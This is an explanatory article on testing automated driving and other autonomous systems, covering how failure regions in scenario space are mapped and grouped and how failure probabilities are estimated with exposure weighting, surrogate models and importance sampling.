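An exact bounding box would score 0.89 instead of 1 when measured against the real disc. It would score 0.65 against the real four-dimensional ball, well below the 0.845 that Wu and colleagues report.

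Boxes drawn around sampled failures also tend to be slightly too small, because the sample rarely includes the most extreme failure in each direction. Wu and colleagues attribute the lower score in four dimensions to this. Their boxes covered more than 90 percent of the region's width in nearly every direction, but the covered fractions multiply across dimensions. If the boxes lay entirely inside the reference boxes, a score of 0.845 means that they filled 69 percent of the reference volume, or 91 percent of the width in each of four directions. With ten parameters, covering 91 percent of the width in each direction would cover only 39 percent of the volume.

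Real failure regions have shapes other than balls, and some fit a box well. The failing cut-ins in the 27,000-run grid formed a roughly rectangular block, so the score of 0.911 is more informative than the other two. Others fit badly. If a car fails whenever the time to collision is too short, the region is a triangle in gap and speed difference, and its bounding box is twice as large. A diagonal band from one corner of the space to the other can fill 10 percent of the space while its bounding box fills all of it.

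Testers can check a box by running a few random tests inside it and measuring the share that fail. Wu and colleagues plan to calculate this share for each box. A box in which 95 percent of tests fail describes a failure region well. If only 5 percent fail, the box shows where to look but is much larger than the failure region.

### One parameter at a time

Maps get worse with every added parameter, so some testers vary only one parameter and measure precisely where the system starts to fail. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) tested seven driving agents in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Six had learned to drive from data, and the seventh, called the expert, is a rule-based program with direct access to the simulator's data.

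In one of their tests, two parked cars leave a corridor that narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 m to nothing. The agent's car is 1.84 m wide. With an allowance for mirrors and clearance, Bulat and colleagues count any corridor below 2.30 m as blocked, and the right decision there is to stop. For each width x they estimate two probabilities:

- *commitment*, the probability that the agent tries to drive through;
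- *competence*, the probability that it gets through without touching anything.

To find the boundary, they fit an S-shaped curve

P(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(x − x*)))

to each set of results. The boundary x* is the width at which the probability is one half, and β sets how sharply the behaviour changes there. In any corridor narrow enough to be below the competence boundary but above the commitment boundary, the agent tends to try and hit something.

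| Agent | Commitment boundary | Competence boundary | Stops in 12 runs at blocked widths | Average driving score in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3.14 m | 3.14 m | 12 | 37.8 |
| TFv6 | 2.82 m | 2.84 m | 12 | 39.1 |
| TF++ | 2.67 m | 2.79 m | 12 | 40.6 |
| HiP-AD | 2.19 m | 2.51 m | 11 | 39.2 |
| BridgeDrive | tries every width | 2.90 m | 0 | 36.1 |
| SimLingo | tries every width | 3.38 m | 0 | 52.2 |

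The last column is CARLA's usual driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. SimLingo drove on at every blocked corridor and touched the parked cars each time, yet it scored higher than every agent that stopped, because it gained more from completing the route than it lost in penalties. BridgeDrive also drove on and touched the cars every time, but it scored lowest. The seventh agent, PlanT 2.0, stopped in three of the 12 runs and scored 44.0.

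Bulat and colleagues propose scoring agents by *decision accuracy*, the average of the rate of clean passes where passing is possible and the rate of stops where it isn't. An agent that always stops scores 0.5. Averaged over the corridor and two tests with oncoming traffic, the expert scored 0.74, TFv6 0.60, SimLingo 0.28 and BridgeDrive 0.26. Even this average can hide a serious change that is obvious from the two curves. When the researchers gave a warehouse robot's navigation software extra training, its decision accuracy rose from 0.34 to 0.50. The retrained robot passed cleanly through every gap that was wide enough, but it no longer stopped at any that were too narrow. In one set of gaps, it went from 15 correct stops out of 15 to none.

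These boundaries are precise only along the tested line. SimLingo needed a wider corridor between the parked cars than any other agent, but in a test with street barriers and a vending machine, it passed cleanly through narrower corridors than any other agent. In another test, Bulat and colleagues placed each of 14 objects in the same roadside position. TFv6 passed 12 of them in every run, but refused to pass a vending machine in two of three runs and a plastic chair in two of three. Three runs per object are too few to be sure of the difference, but a map of widths and distances would omit the type of object.

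The S-shaped curve also relies on the system failing on one side of the boundary and passing on the other. In the invented cut-in example, a tester who fixed the gap at 41 m and varied the speed difference would cross both failure regions, with safe scenarios in between, a pattern that a curve with a single boundary can't describe. At a gap of 70 m, the same tester would find no failures. Some of the agents' results with oncoming traffic were similarly irregular. BridgeDrive crashed at easy gaps as well as hard ones, and the interval for its boundary ran from 4.2 to 8.2 seconds.

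Testing in one dimension also takes a lot of computing time. CARLA can produce different outcomes from identical inputs, so each variant needs several runs. With only three runs per variant, testing all seven agents took about 220 hours on one graphics processor, and the intervals of neighbouring agents often overlap.

A boundary also doesn't show how severe the failures beyond it are. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, added noise to the camera images of Alpamayo R1, a driving model that also explains its decisions in words. For each type of situation, they looked for the highest of four noise levels at which the planned path's error stayed within 15 percent of its usual value. That level was 50 for lane keeping and 70, the highest tested, for stopping at signs and lights. When a disturbance such as noise or fog changed the model's explanation, the planned path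 deviated very far from the undisturbed one in 11.8 percent of cases at signs and lights, compared with 2.9 percent for lane keeping. Stopping tolerated more noise, but its errors were more often severe. The difference in tolerance is uncertain, because stopping stayed within the limit at level 70 in only 56 percent of resampled datasets. Large deviations also don't always mean a collision.

### Does one region have one cause?

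Engineers want a map partly because it may save them from investigating every failure. Wu and colleagues conclude that all failures in a region share a mechanism, so analysing one scenario from each region is enough.

As evidence, they compared two cut-ins. The search had found a single failure region, and they picked the two failing scenarios in it that were farthest apart. In one, the other car started 31 m ahead at 23.5 m/s and took 3.0 seconds to change lanes. In the other, it started 49 m ahead at 20.0 m/s and took 2.0 seconds. Both times, the system under test kept its speed while the other car entered its lane, and braked only when the lane change was almost complete.

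Two scenarios from one region of one system can't establish a general rule, although choosing the most distant pair was sensible because they are more likely to differ than two neighbours. Schütt, Otten and Sax (2023) found a counterexample in *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems*. They simulated about 300 encounters between a turning car and a car going straight across a junction, and the crashes formed one connected region in the scenario space. In the part of that region next to the scenarios in which the other car crossed first, the car under test drove into the other car. Further into the region, the other car caused the accidents.

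An engineer who analysed one scenario from that region might conclude that the system was at fault or that it was not, and either conclusion would be wrong for part of the region. A single fault, such as late braking, can also cause failures in several separate regions.

### Grouping failures by what happened

Schütt and colleagues argue that distance in the scenario space is a poor guide to how similarly two runs unfolded. They instead group runs by how similar the car's path was, or how similarly the danger rose and fell. They compare runs with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses time to align them, so the same manoeuvre counts as similar even if it starts a second later. In a scenario with a pedestrian crossing in front of a turning car, they reduced about 400 runs to 32 representative ones. Comparing every run with every other is slow. It took about three hours for 300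 runs and would take 15 days for 3,375.

In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) describe each failure as a sequence of events. They tested two learned driving controllers on a simulated two-lane highway with one other car. The other car could change lanes, speed up or slow down at each of up to 40 time steps, and they also varied both cars' starting positions, lanes, directions and speeds. A map of all these variables would have dozens of dimensions.

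They first discarded crashes in which the other car had left too little room to react, and removed near-duplicates. They then grouped the remaining failures in four steps:

1. Label every time step with what happened, such as "the other car cuts in", "the other car brakes in the same lane" or "nothing".
2. For each pair of failures, count the fewest labels that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other. This is the *edit distance* d.
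3. Link each failure to those most similar to it, and give each link a weight of 1/(1 + d).
4. Use a community-detection algorithm, of the kind used to find circles of friends in social networks, to find groups with many strong links inside them and few to the outside.

This reduced about 200 failures for each controller to about 12 patterns. Humeniuk and colleagues watched videos of representative failures and confirmed that the controllers were at fault. In one pattern, the controller failed to brake when the car ahead slowed down. In another, it changed lanes with too little space. In a third, less obvious pattern, it followed the other car's lane change too closely and hit it from the side. Engineers can start work from such descriptions, but if they had only ranges of starting positions and speeds, they would still have to find out what went wrong.

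The number of patterns partly reflects the researchers' choices, because they tuned the grouping until it matched how they had sorted about 100 failures by hand into seven groups. The algorithm also assigns every failure to a group, so a failure unlike any other can go unnoticed in a large group. DBSCAN would have set it aside as noise.

A more basic problem is that the edit distance counts time steps as well as events, so a longer pause can count for more than a change in the events themselves. Suppose the other car cuts in, two uneventful steps pass, and then it brakes. If the pause lasts six steps instead, the edit distance from the original run is 4, but if the controller cuts in instead of the other car, with the same timing, the distance is only 1. Recording each event once and leaving out the empty steps would remove the effect of pauses, although it would also discard timing that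 sometimes matters.

Event groups have no boundary or volume in the scenario space, so testers who need to know how large a failure region is still need a map. They can show the groups on the map by plotting each group's scenarios by their parameters, as Schütt and colleagues did with their clusters. If one region contains several groups, it needs more than one investigation.

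## From a failure region to a probability

Testers can judge risk from a map by comparing systems on the volume of their failure regions alone or by weighting the map with exposure data.

### Ranking systems by volume

*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* recommends using only the volume of the failure region, without weighting scenarios by exposure. Exposure data covering every driving situation are expensive to collect and never complete, and their errors carry over into the failure probability. Sampling by exposure also produces few dangerous scenarios, whereas uniform sampling gives each scenario the same chance of being selected.

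In the main experiment, a car follows another in a single lane. A concrete scenario fixes the starting gap (5 to 100 m), both cars' starting speeds (0 to 40 m/s) and the leader's acceleration in every 0.2-second time step, so a 25-step scenario has 28 parameters. A run is dangerous if the time to collision falls to 1 second or less. The controller under test sets the car's acceleration to

a = k₁(gap − τv) + k₂(v_lead − v),

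where v is the car's own speed and τ the time gap it tries to keep. This controller produced the dangerous shares of 3.6 percent for one time step and 17.2 percent for 25.

With a linear controller, the safe scenarios form a convex solid with flat faces, and the researchers could calculate its volume exactly. For five time steps, the calculation took 36 minutes, while random sampling took 18 seconds and came within 1 percent of the exact answer.

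Sampling works well here because failures are common. They fill 17.2 percent of the space, so about 480 uniform runs estimate that share with a relative standard error of 10 percent. Smaller failure regions require more runs. For a car that fails in 0.1 percent of the space, the same precision takes about 100,000.

The researchers also fitted k₁, k₂ and τ to field recordings of six production cars with adaptive cruise control, and ranked the cars by volume.

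| Car, from smallest to largest dangerous share | Reaction to speed difference, k₂ | Reaction to gap, k₁ | Desired time gap, τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.308 | 0.001 | 0.47 s |
| E | 0.257 | 0.003 | 2.23 s |
| D | 0.249 | 0.006 | 2.00 s |
| B | 0.241 | 0.004 | 2.38 s |
| F | 0.168 | 0.012 | 2.42 s |
| A | 0.156 | 0.018 | 1.38 s |

The best car, C, has by far the shortest desired time gap. The paper attributes this surprising result to the car's strong reaction to speed differences, and the cars do rank in order of k₂, from highest to lowest. Car C also hardly reacts to the gap. Being 10 m too close adds only 0.01 m/s² of braking, so its desired time gap has almost no effect within a 5-second run.

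In steady traffic, the fitted model would settle at that time gap over several minutes, 14 m behind the leader at 30 m/s. The test instead draws every car's starting gap evenly from 5 to 100 m, regardless of the distance the car would keep by itself. The volume share therefore leaves out the risk a car creates by following too closely.

### When volume and probability agree

The paper offers a theorem in support of its method: for highly automated vehicles, comparing volumes and comparing probabilities give approximately the same result. The proof starts from the fact that scenarios in which both systems fail, or neither does, cancel out of any comparison. If D₁ is the set of scenarios in which only system 1 fails, and D₂ the set in which only system 2 fails, then

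difference in failing volume = vol(D₁) − vol(D₂)

difference in failure probability = ∫_{D₁} f(x) dx − ∫_{D₂} f(x) dx.

If the exposure density f(x) is about the same throughout D₁ and D₂, the second difference is a constant times the first, so both measures rank the systems in the same order. The theorem depends on this premise. The paper argues that it holds for good systems because they disagree on few scenarios, most of them unlikely borderline cases.

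But unlikely scenarios can differ greatly in how unlikely they are. If a parameter follows a normal distribution, values one standard deviation from the mean are about 55 times as common as values three away, which are about 3,000 times as common as values five away. The density therefore varies more among rare scenarios than among common ones.

Suppose that, in the invented cut-in example, one version of the software fails only in region A and another fails only in region B.

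| | Fails only in A | Fails only in B |
|---|---|---|
| Volume share | 4% | 0.1% |
| Failures per million cut-ins | 1 | 50 |

Ranking by volume favours the version that fails in B because its failing volume is a fortieth of the other version's, but its risk is fifty times higher. Both versions pass at least 99.995 percent of real cut-ins and fail only in rare scenarios, so both fit the paper's description of good systems. The premise fails because the exposure density is 2,000 times higher in B than in A.

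Ranking two systems by failure volume is reliable when one system's failures include all of the other's. If an update removes some failures and adds none, the failure probability cannot rise, whatever the exposure distribution. In other cases, even rough exposure data can show whether the ranking is right. If the density varies by at most a factor of k across D₁ and D₂, the ranking by volume is right whenever the two volumes differ by more than a factor of k. In the example, the volumes differ by a factor of 40 and the densities by a factor of 2,000, so volume alone can't show which system is more likely to fail.

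The paper did not test the theorem on data, and suggests comparing its results with estimates of crash risk as future work.

### Weighting the map by exposure

*An Approach to Systematic Data Acquisition and Data-Driven Simulation* (2024) gives a memorable example of why exposure matters. A car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead needs fixing first, while failing to detect a zebra on a zebra crossing may be a risk that developers can accept. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019) turns this idea into a number for each scenario, its *criticality*:

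criticality of x = (chance of failure in x) × (exposure of x).

The first factor comes from a surrogate model of the car and the second from naturalistic driving data. Adding up the criticality of every scenario gives the failure probability.

If the map consists of boxes, like the one Wu and colleagues produce, testers can multiply the frequency of scenarios in each box by the share of those scenarios that fail. In region B, every cut-in fails, but a dataset the size of Safety Pilot's would contain only about 21 such cut-ins from which to estimate their frequency. That count has a relative standard error of 22 percent, which only more driving data can reduce.

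### Bayesian safety validation

Moss and colleagues build the map and the probability together. Their method, Bayesian safety validation, needs only a pass or fail result from each test and a known exposure distribution. It repeats the following steps:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the results so far. For every scenario x, it gives a predicted failure probability h(x) and an uncertainty σ(x).
2. Choose three new tests, one by each of the rules below.
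3. Run them and add the results.

The rules serve different purposes:

- **Explore:** pick the scenario with the highest value of σ(x) · f(x)^(1/ct), where t is the number of the current round and c is a constant. This favours scenarios that are both uncertain and common.
- **Refine the boundary:** pick the scenario with the highest value of [h(x)(1 − h(x)) + λσ(x)] · f(x)^(1/ct). The product h(1 − h) is largest where h is one half, which is where the model predicts the boundary. The constant λ, set to 0.1, adds some weight for uncertainty.
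- **Sample likely failures:** draw a scenario at random from the predicted failure region, in proportion to its exposure. The region includes every scenario with h(x) + λσ(x) of at least 0.5, so it extends slightly beyond the predicted boundary.

The exponent 1/ct in the exploration rule makes exposure matter less over time. With c = 1 and equal uncertainty, a scenario in region B gets 2,000 times the priority of one in region A in the first round, but only about twice as much by the tenth. The search therefore starts with common scenarios and gradually spreads to the rest of the space.

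After the last round, Moss and colleagues put a fine grid over the scenario space and let the surrogate predict the result at each grid point. The failure probability is the exposure-weighted share of predicted failures,

p̂ = Σ f(xᵢ) Î(xᵢ) / Σ f(xᵢ),

where Î(xᵢ) is 1 if h(xᵢ) is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. This is importance sampling with the surrogate in place of the simulator, so a grid of 500 by 500 points costs almost nothing. The approach works for two parameters, but six would require more than 10¹⁶ grid points.

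### How good the map has to be

Moss and colleagues tested the method on three mathematical problems with known answers. They compared it with surrogates that were also trained on 999 tests, but those tests were spread over the space without regard to earlier results.

| Failure regions | Error with a regular grid of tests | Error with uniform random tests | Error with the three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
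| Shape modelled on the runway detector's | 58% | 26% | 0.7% |
| Two squares | 26% | 17% | 0.7% |
| Three rounded regions | 0.3% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

In the first problem, failures fill about a third of the space but are so unlikely that plain sampling gave no estimate after 252,500 runs. The surrogate trained on the regular grid was correct over 99.3 percent of the space, but its estimate of the failure probability was off by 58 percent. Nearly all of the failure probability lies in a small part of the failure region, so errors there affect the estimate far more than errors elsewhere. The three rules place more tests in that part. Their advantage over the regular grid was much smaller in the third problem, where the grid was already accurate.

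To see what each rule contributes, Moss and colleagues repeated the two-square problem with only 90 tests per search and different combinations of rules.

| Rules used | Tests that failed | Error in failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | 4% | 4.4% |
| Refine the boundary | 41% | 94% |
| Sample likely failures | 71% | 22% |
| Refine and sample | 44% | 25% |
| Explore and refine | 19% | 18% |
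| Explore and sample | 32% | 10% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Exploration contributed most to the accuracy of the estimate. Boundary refinement alone concentrated on one of the two squares, and sampling likely failures found the most failures but did not give a good estimate. Using all three rules was only slightly more accurate than exploring alone, but it also found a failure about eight times as likely. Each average comes from five searches, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

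For the runway detector, the scenario space covers glide slope angles from 1 to 7 degrees and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. The search found several separate failure regions, and the estimated failure probability settled at 0.58 percent after just over 400 tests. Plain sampling would have needed about 17,000 runs to reach a relative standard error of 10 percent. With 999 runs, that error would have been about 42 percent.

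Nobody knows the detector's true failure probability, so the error of the 0.58 percent estimate is unknown. An estimate can converge to a wrong value if the surrogate has a consistent error. Moss and colleagues reported that developers were using the method alongside standard procedures to support US Federal Aviation Administration certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

For systems that behave differently each time they run the same scenario, the estimate uses the outcomes of the real tests instead of the surrogate's predictions, weights them by exposure, and includes a confidence interval. In a simulated navigation task with a failure probability of about 0.04 percent, about 9 percent of the tests chosen with this method failed.

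### Correcting the surrogate with real runs

If the surrogate's estimate of region B is 10 percent too wide in both directions, the estimated area is 21 percent too large. Assuming the exposure density is the same just outside B as inside it, the estimated failure probability rises from 5.1 to about 6.2 in 100,000. A finer grid would not correct this error, because the error comes from the surrogate's boundary.

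Booth and Renganathan (2024), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, found that such errors persist when testers are limited to a few hundred runs. Surrogates quickly locate the boundary roughly, then improve very little. Booth and Renganathan therefore stop refining the boundary once the estimate settles. They draw a large sample of scenarios from the exposure distribution and use the remaining runs to test those whose predicted result is least certain, where the predicted failure probability is close to one half. They then replace those predictions with the real results. On their benchmark problems, this worked better than using every run to refine the boundary.

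It also beat surrogate-guided importance sampling, which they considered too variable with so few runs. They objected that its accuracy depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of proposal distribution, and that the final estimate ignores most of the information in the surrogate.

In a later paper, they returned to importance sampling and tried to remove those weaknesses. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, use every run both to train the surrogate and to estimate the failure probability. They split that probability into two parts:

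p = E_f[Î(x)] + E_f[I(x) − Î(x)].

Here E_f is the average over the exposure distribution, I(x) is the real result and Î(x) is the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate can supply the first average from millions of predictions, each of which takes little compute. The second average corrects for wrong predictions and requires real runs, weighted as in ordinary importance sampling. In the example with region B drawn too wide, the first average would be 61.5 predicted failures per million cut-ins, and real runs in the margin around B would show that about 10.5 of those are passes.

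To correct the surrogate's bias, testers have to keep some runs out of its training. A Gaussian process without a noise term, as in the paper's formulas, reproduces the results of its training runs exactly, so the training runs contribute nothing to the correction.

Even so, the estimates were accurate on the paper's test problems, which suggests the surrogates themselves were good. One problem has four separate failure regions and a failure probability of about 9 in 100,000. Estimates settled close to that value after roughly 200 runs. For a steel shaft under bending and torsion, fewer than 100 runs were enough to estimate a failure probability of 4.7 in a million.

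The shaft's failures follow from smooth textbook formulas, which suit a Gaussian process. A fault that appears suddenly within a narrow range of gaps and speeds would be harder to learn. Renganathan and Booth acknowledge that discontinuities and large numbers of parameters can cause problems.

### A bound that holds for a finite number of runs

An approval authority cannot tell from an estimate of 5.1 in 100,000 how high the true value might be. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* uses the map to calculate an upper bound on that value. A viable initial set is a set of starting conditions from which a controller is supposed to meet its requirements. Engineers often derive such a set from a simplified model, then need to know how often the real system, or a more detailed simulation, would fail when started from those conditions.

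The method has three steps:

1. Train a Gaussian process classifier on simulated runs, mostly near the predicted boundary and sometimes at random. Draw a simple shape around the scenarios it predicts will fail.
2. Draw a share s of the final tests from that failure-prone set and the rest from the exposure distribution. This is defensive importance sampling, which keeps every weight at or below 1/(1 − s).
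3. Calculate the average Z and the variance V of the weighted results from N tests. A passing test counts as zero.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the failure probability is then no higher than

Z + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7 ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)(1 − s)).

The second term shrinks if the learned set makes the weighted results less variable. The third term depends only on the number of tests, the confidence level and the maximum weight. The bound remains valid even if the learned set is wrong, because some tests still come from the exposure distribution, but a poor set makes the bound looser.

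In the paper's cruise-control experiment, the researchers calculated the safe starting conditions for a car that brakes at 8 m/s² and tested a car that brakes at 3 m/s². The true failure probability was 0.845 percent, and the new bound approached it faster than a standard bound based on plain sampling.

The gain was smaller for a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables. After a million tests, the new bound was 1.38 percent and the standard bound was 1.43 percent, both at 99.9999 percent confidence. The true value was about 1.37 percent. The learned set had missed some of the failures.

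Neither system's failures were especially rare. In the cut-in example, the third term would dominate. With half of the tests from the learned set and 95 percent confidence, that term is about 17/N. For the bound to come within 10 percent of the true failure probability, N would have to be about 3.4 million. Plain sampling that finds no failures gives a bound of 3/N, nearly six times tighter.

The formula requires so many runs because it has to allow for failures outside the learned set, each of which could have the maximum weight. A map can make an estimate precise with few runs, but proving an upper bound without assuming the map is correct takes far more.

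### Using the map to place the tests

Testers can also use the map to guide further sampling. *A Versatile Approach to Evaluating and Testing Automated Vehicles*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), is an early example for cars. They ran 20,000 simulated lane changes on a grid, trained a classifier to find the crash region, and moved their proposal distribution towards the most likely crashes in it. They then needed about 200,000 more runs for an estimate within 40 percent, at 95 percent confidence. By their calculation, plain sampling would have taken 12 billion runs.

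For the car with failure regions A and B, suppose the testers know both regions. They draw half of the tests uniformly from the whole space, a quarter from A and a quarter from B. The share of tests that land in each region is

A: 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.27

B: 0.5 × 0.001 + 0.25 = 0.2505.

The weight of a failure is its region's exposure divided by this share, so

E_q[I w²] = 0.000001²/0.27 + 0.00005²/0.2505 ≈ 9.98 × 10⁻⁹.

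Dividing by p², which is 2.60 × 10⁻⁹, gives 3.84. A relative standard error of 10 percent therefore takes

n = 100 × (3.84 − 1) ≈ 284 runs.

That compares with 96,000 for uniform sampling, but excludes the runs that produced the map. A uniform search would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of hitting region B at least once, and more to find its edges.

If the testers were certain that the map was exact, they could add up the exposures of the two regions and run no further tests. The extra runs check that the regions really fail and look for failures elsewhere. How many they need depends on how the map is wrong:

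| Map used to place half of the tests | Runs for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|
| Both regions, exact | 284 |
| Both regions, with a box twice as large as B | 670 |
| One large box around A and B together | 14,100 |
| Both regions, with a box that covers 91% of B's width in each direction | 33,000 |
| Region A only | 192,000 |

Testers should enlarge boxes drawn around observed failures before sampling. Making a box too large wastes some tests on safe scenarios, but making it slightly too small is much worse, because failures just outside it are rare in the sample and have very large weights.

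The case in the last row is worse than having no map. With 284 runs, there is also an 87 percent chance that no run would land in region B. The testers would then estimate a failure probability of about one in a million, a fiftieth of the true value, with an apparent error of only 6 percent.

The 10 percent error also excludes uncertainty in the exposure data. If the exposure of region B is estimated from 21 recorded cut-ins, the total error of the 284-run estimate is about 24 percent, and more simulation could not reduce it below about 22 percent.

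## Checking for failure regions that were missed

Suppose testers run 1,000 evenly spread cut-ins and none lands in region B. This happens 37 percent of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). About 40 runs fail, all in region A, and each has a weight of 0.000025, so the estimated failure probability is

40 × 0.000025 / 1,000 = 0.000001.

The testers report about one failure per million cut-ins, with a relative standard error of about 1/√40, or 16 percent. The true failure probability is 51 times higher.

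A map based on the same runs would outline region A and show the area around B as safe. Missing a region is the most dangerous error in either kind of assessment, because it makes the car look safer than it is and nothing in the results reveals the mistake.

### Why the error estimate gives no warning

The standard error reflects only the variation among the runs the testers made. The table shows what they would report after 1,000 uniform tests, depending on how many land in B.

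| Tests that land in B | Chance | Estimated failures per million cut-ins | Apparent relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 37% | 51 | 98% |
| 2 | 18% | 101 | 70% |

Testers whose estimate happens to be right see an estimated error of 98 percent and will probably keep testing, while those whose estimate is 51 times too low see 16 percent and may stop. The estimator is still unbiased because overestimates balance the low estimates on average.

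Concentrating tests on known failures can make the problem much worse. Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* for a single disturbance X with a standard normal distribution. The system fails if X is at least γ or at most −kγ, but the testers know only about the first region and sample X from a normal distribution centred on γ.

If γ = 4 and k = 0.9, the system fails at 4 and above and at −3.6 and below. The failure probability is 19.1 in 100,000, and the lower region accounts for 15.9 of that. A test drawn from the shifted bell curve lands in the lower region about once in 70 trillion runs. After 10,000 runs, the testers would estimate a failure probability of about 3.2 in 100,000, a sixth of the true value, with an apparent error of about 2 percent. Any realistic number of further runs would reduce the apparent error without correcting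 the estimate.

According to *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025), a poorly chosen proposal with too few runs generally either produces no failures or estimates the probability of only part of the failure event. Roughly e^D runs are needed, where D is the relative entropy between the ideal proposal and the one in use, a measure of how much they differ. For uniform tests of the example car, e^D is about 850. But calculating D requires knowing where the failures are.

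*The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that a small estimated variance is necessary but not sufficient for convergence. For any tolerance, a check based on the variance will very probably declare convergence within a number of runs that is the same for every problem. That number can be extremely large, so the theorem shows that the check is flawed in principle but doesn't predict when it will fail.

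Surrogate models have a similar weakness. In *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, Yeh (2026) studied Gaussian process surrogates on eleven engineering and mathematical problems with 2 to 100 parameters. The stopping rule added up the surrogate's estimated probability of misclassifying each scenario in a large random sample. The search ended when this total was at most 2 percent of the number of predicted failures twice in a row. A scenario that the surrogate confidently classifies as safe adds almost nothing to the total, even if the surrogate is wrong.

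In 198 of Yeh's runs, the surrogate had not properly learned at least one failure region, and all 198 underestimated the failure probability. Of these runs, 17 satisfied the stopping rule, with estimates between 38 and 89 percent of the true value. The other 181 used up their budget without satisfying the rule, so there was some warning in most cases.

### How many tests it takes to hit a region

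By the 3/n rule, about 3,000 uniform tests give a 95 percent chance of hitting region B or any other region of that size. Such testing limits how large an undiscovered region is likely to be, but not how often traffic enters it. The same 3,000 tests would miss a region a tenth the size of B 74 percent of the time. If cut-ins in that region were as common as the average for the scenario space, they would cause 100 failures per million cut-ins, about twice the car's known failure probability. If they were ten times as common, they would cause 1,000.

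Testers can still miss region B if they cover the space with a grid. Wu and colleagues' stopping rule requires tests in 80 percent of the grid cells, and testers can meet it without running a single test in B. On a ten-by-ten grid, B would fill a tenth of one cell, so even a test in that cell could miss it.

Tests drawn from real traffic have the opposite weakness. The following table adds a third invented region, C, which is tiny but common.

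| Region | Share of the space | Exposure, per million cut-ins | Uniform tests for a 95% chance of a hit | Tests drawn from traffic for the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 1 | 75 | 3 million |
| B | 0.1% | 50 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| C | 0.01% | 1,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 |

Testers who run 3,000 tests of each kind would probably find all three. They could still miss a region that is both small and fairly rare, and several such regions could add up to a substantial risk.

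### An upper bound from an enlarged failure region

Arief and colleagues propose estimating the probability of a larger set of scenarios that is certain to contain every failure, which gives an upper bound on the failure probability. Their method, Deep-PrAE, assumes *orthogonal monotonicity*: if the system fails in a scenario, it also fails in every scenario that is at least as extreme in all parameters.

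It follows that a system that passes a test would also pass every scenario that is milder in all parameters. Each passing test therefore clears a whole box of scenarios, and all failures must lie outside these boxes. The method has five steps:

1. Run a first batch of tests, using any accelerated method, such as cross-entropy.
2. Train a neural network on the results to predict which scenarios fail.
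3. Lower the network's threshold for predicting a failure until every scenario it still predicts to be safe lies inside a cleared box. The remaining scenarios form an *outer approximation*, which contains the whole failure region and some safe scenarios.
4. Find the dominating points of this set, as explained below.
5. Sample scenarios around those points and estimate the set's probability by importance sampling.

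The last step uses only the network's predictions, so it needs no more simulator runs. Testers could skip the network and use everything outside the boxes as the failure region, but the boxes have a jagged boundary. In one experiment, skipping the network produced 64 dominating points where two were enough, and the upper bound was up to a hundred times looser.

*Dominating points* determine where to sample. Suppose the parameters follow a bell curve with mean λ and covariance matrix Σ. The first dominating point a is the most likely failure. It accounts for every failure x that satisfies

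(a − λ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − a) ≥ 0.

If the parameters are independent and vary equally, the search sets aside the failures beyond a flat surface that passes through the first dominating point, a, at a right angle to the line from the mean, λ, to a. The most likely failure on λ's side of that surface is the second dominating point. The search continues until every failure lies beyond at least one such surface. A convex failure region has only one dominating point.

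These surfaces limit the weights. If testers centre the bell curve at a, no failure beyond the surface can have a larger weight than a, but failures on the near side can have enormous weights. In the earlier example with one disturbance, every failure in the lower region has a weight above five billion. A reliable proposal therefore needs a bell curve at every dominating point.

With a bell curve at each one, and under some technical conditions, importance sampling earns what Arief and colleagues call an *efficiency certificate*. For a given relative accuracy, the number of runs then grows only as a power of log(1/p), not as 1/p. Deep-PrAE has a *relaxed efficiency certificate*, which limits errors in one direction only:

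P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ.

The probability that the estimate is more than a fraction ε below the truth is at most δ, but the estimate may be too high by any amount. This relaxation allows the network to make mistakes, as long as they enlarge the failure region it predicts.

The failing tests give a lower bound on p. Under the same assumption, the system fails in every scenario more extreme than a failing test, so p is at least the total probability of these scenarios. If the upper and lower bounds are far apart, the testers need more tests near the boundary.

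### How loose the bound becomes

Arief and colleagues first tested the methods on a two-parameter problem with two dominating points and failure probabilities as low as 4 in 10²⁴. Cross-entropy with a single bell curve found only one of the points. Its estimates were about 50 percent too low, yet their apparent error was mostly below 5 percent. Splitting gave estimates that were 30 to 40 percent too low. Deep-PrAE's bounds always contained the true value, although its first batch of tests came from the same single-curve method. Cross-entropy with two bell curves was also accurate, but using it requires knowing how many curves are needed.

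*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) includes a harder problem in which the system fails everywhere outside a five-dimensional ball, so every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point. Even with 75 bell curves, cross-entropy underestimated the failure probability, although its apparent error was small. Deep-PrAE gave valid upper bounds. For a ten-step random walk, Deep-PrAE's upper bound was at most 2.5 times the true probability.

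The same paper simulates one car following another for a minute, with 15 random changes to the lead car's throttle. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs, so the true crash probability is unknown. Splitting and single-curve cross-entropy gave lower estimates of it than two more elaborate methods, which suggests that the first two methods missed some failures.

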